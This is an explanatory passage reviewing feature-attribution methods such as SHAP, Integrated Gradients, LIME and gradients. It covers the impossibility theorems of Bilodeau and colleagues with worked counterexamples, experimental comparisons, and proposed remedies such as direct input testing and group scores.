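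Monteiro Paes and colleagues' evaluation of MExGen is narrower. It compares ways of removing parts of a prompt for summarisation and question answering, and includes language models' own explanations of their answers. One of its methods, C-LIME, shares a name with Continuous LIME, the method that equals SmoothGrad, but the two work differently. MExGen's version fits a linear model to prompts with only a few pieces missing, and uses about 5 or 10 altered prompts per piece where LIME would use thousands.

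Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen was more faithful than the alternatives, including self-explanations from the model DeepSeek-V3, because its top-scored pieces had more effect on the output. People also rated some methods as more faithful than others that had performed similarly in the automated tests, but those ratings measure plausibility. The study can help someone choose among black-box methods, but it doesn't compare them with gradient-based methods.

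### Are the differences within a family larger than those between families?

In several of these tests, methods from the same family gave different results. Combining the same gradients in a different way changed a score by 0.43 in Atanasova and colleagues' tests, and the gradient methods split into two groups in Krishna and colleagues' results. In the Noiser comparison, the two intervention methods differ by 1.35 on the factual task, while leave-one-out, LIME and the average of the five gradient methods all score between 0.44 and 0.47.

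Exceptions include the news articles in Krishna and colleagues' study. On LongRA, LIME did worse than every gradient method, but one method is too few to represent all surrogates. No study in this group varied the family while holding the baseline, feature size and method of combining scores constant. The results therefore show how particular implementations rank on particular tests, not that one family is generally more faithful than another.

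### What the impossibility theorems prove

Experiments can't rule out that a better test would show one family to be superior. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what anyone could conclude from the scores, using any method of interpreting them. Their theorems concern methods that satisfy both completeness and *linearity*. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

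Now suppose a user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its present value. For example, would raising the feature raise the output or lower it? The user sees the scores and applies some rule to choose between behaviour A and behaviour B. Let p_A be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all the models that behave like A, and let p_B be the same for B. The main theorem states that

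$$p_A + p_B \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so in the worst case no rule can do better than guessing.

Two models with one feature show why. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises steadily from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also outputs 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for both models, even though raising x near the input raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with more features, since the model can ignore the others.

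Conversely, the same construction can produce two models that behave identically near the input but get different scores because they differ near the baseline.

The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the interval the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with linear pieces outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition if the behaviours in question are piecewise linear, but a class that contains only linear models does not.

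The theorem shows that SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores alone can't rule out the bad cases, not that the methods are wrong about most models. The score of 1 is correct, since each model's output rose by exactly that much from the baseline, but this total doesn't reveal how the model behaves near the input. A separate result covers average performance for a very simple class of models, f(x) = ax^n − x with a drawn at random. For certain baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models.

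### Which families do the theorems reach?

The theorem covers methods from all three families. It applies to Shapley values, whether computed by intervention or by fitting KernelSHAP, and to Integrated Gradients. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or leave-one-out, which are not complete. The example above still applies to leave-one-out, which gives both one-feature models a score of 1, as does a linear surrogate fitted to on/off masks.

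Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that the plain gradient can succeed where complete and linear methods fail. They call a model insensitive to a feature if changing the feature by up to δ changes the output by at most δε/2, and sensitive if the output changes by more than δε. By their proposition, the gradient always distinguishes the two cases when δ is small enough.

The claim as stated is too strong because it requires one δ to work for every model in the class. Let ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, and compare a constant model with 20(z − x)², where z is the feature's new value. Both models have zero gradient at x, but the second is sensitive because its output changes by 0.2 when z moves from x by 0.1. For any smaller δ, a steeper curve gives a similar counterexample. The claim holds if δ may depend on the model, or if slopes in the class can't change arbitrarily fast.

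To test whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the change in output. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds small Gaussian noise often did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

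The local methods had an advantage here, as Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge, because both questions concerned small changes. They also took a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, which may have hurt the complete methods' results on the first question. For a linear model, a complete score is the weight times the feature's difference from the baseline. If the weight is 2, the feature is −1 and the baseline is 0, the score is −2, although raising the feature would raise the output. A baseline at the feature's minimum avoids this error because no value lies below it. Integrated Gradients did better with that baseline than with zero, which was the average of the data.

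### The proposed remedy

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. Someone who wants to know whether a higher income would help a loan application can enter several higher incomes and look at the outputs. This is an input intervention, but the user chooses the change to match the question and doesn't compress the results into one score.

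Testing can give a guaranteed answer about sensitivity to a single feature if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does. To find out whether moving the feature by up to 0.05 changes the output by 0.01, the user can try moves of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If none of these changes the output, it can't have risen or fallen by more than 0.005 in between. When features can move together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of this size more than 90% of the time. Users of a large neural network also rarely know a useful limit on how fast its output can change.

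*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the impossibility paper offers no clear suggestions on how to proceed, which overlooks this remedy. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features, because separate scores that add up can't represent even some simple functions. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Two separate scores would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. A single score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both features are present, describes the function exactly.
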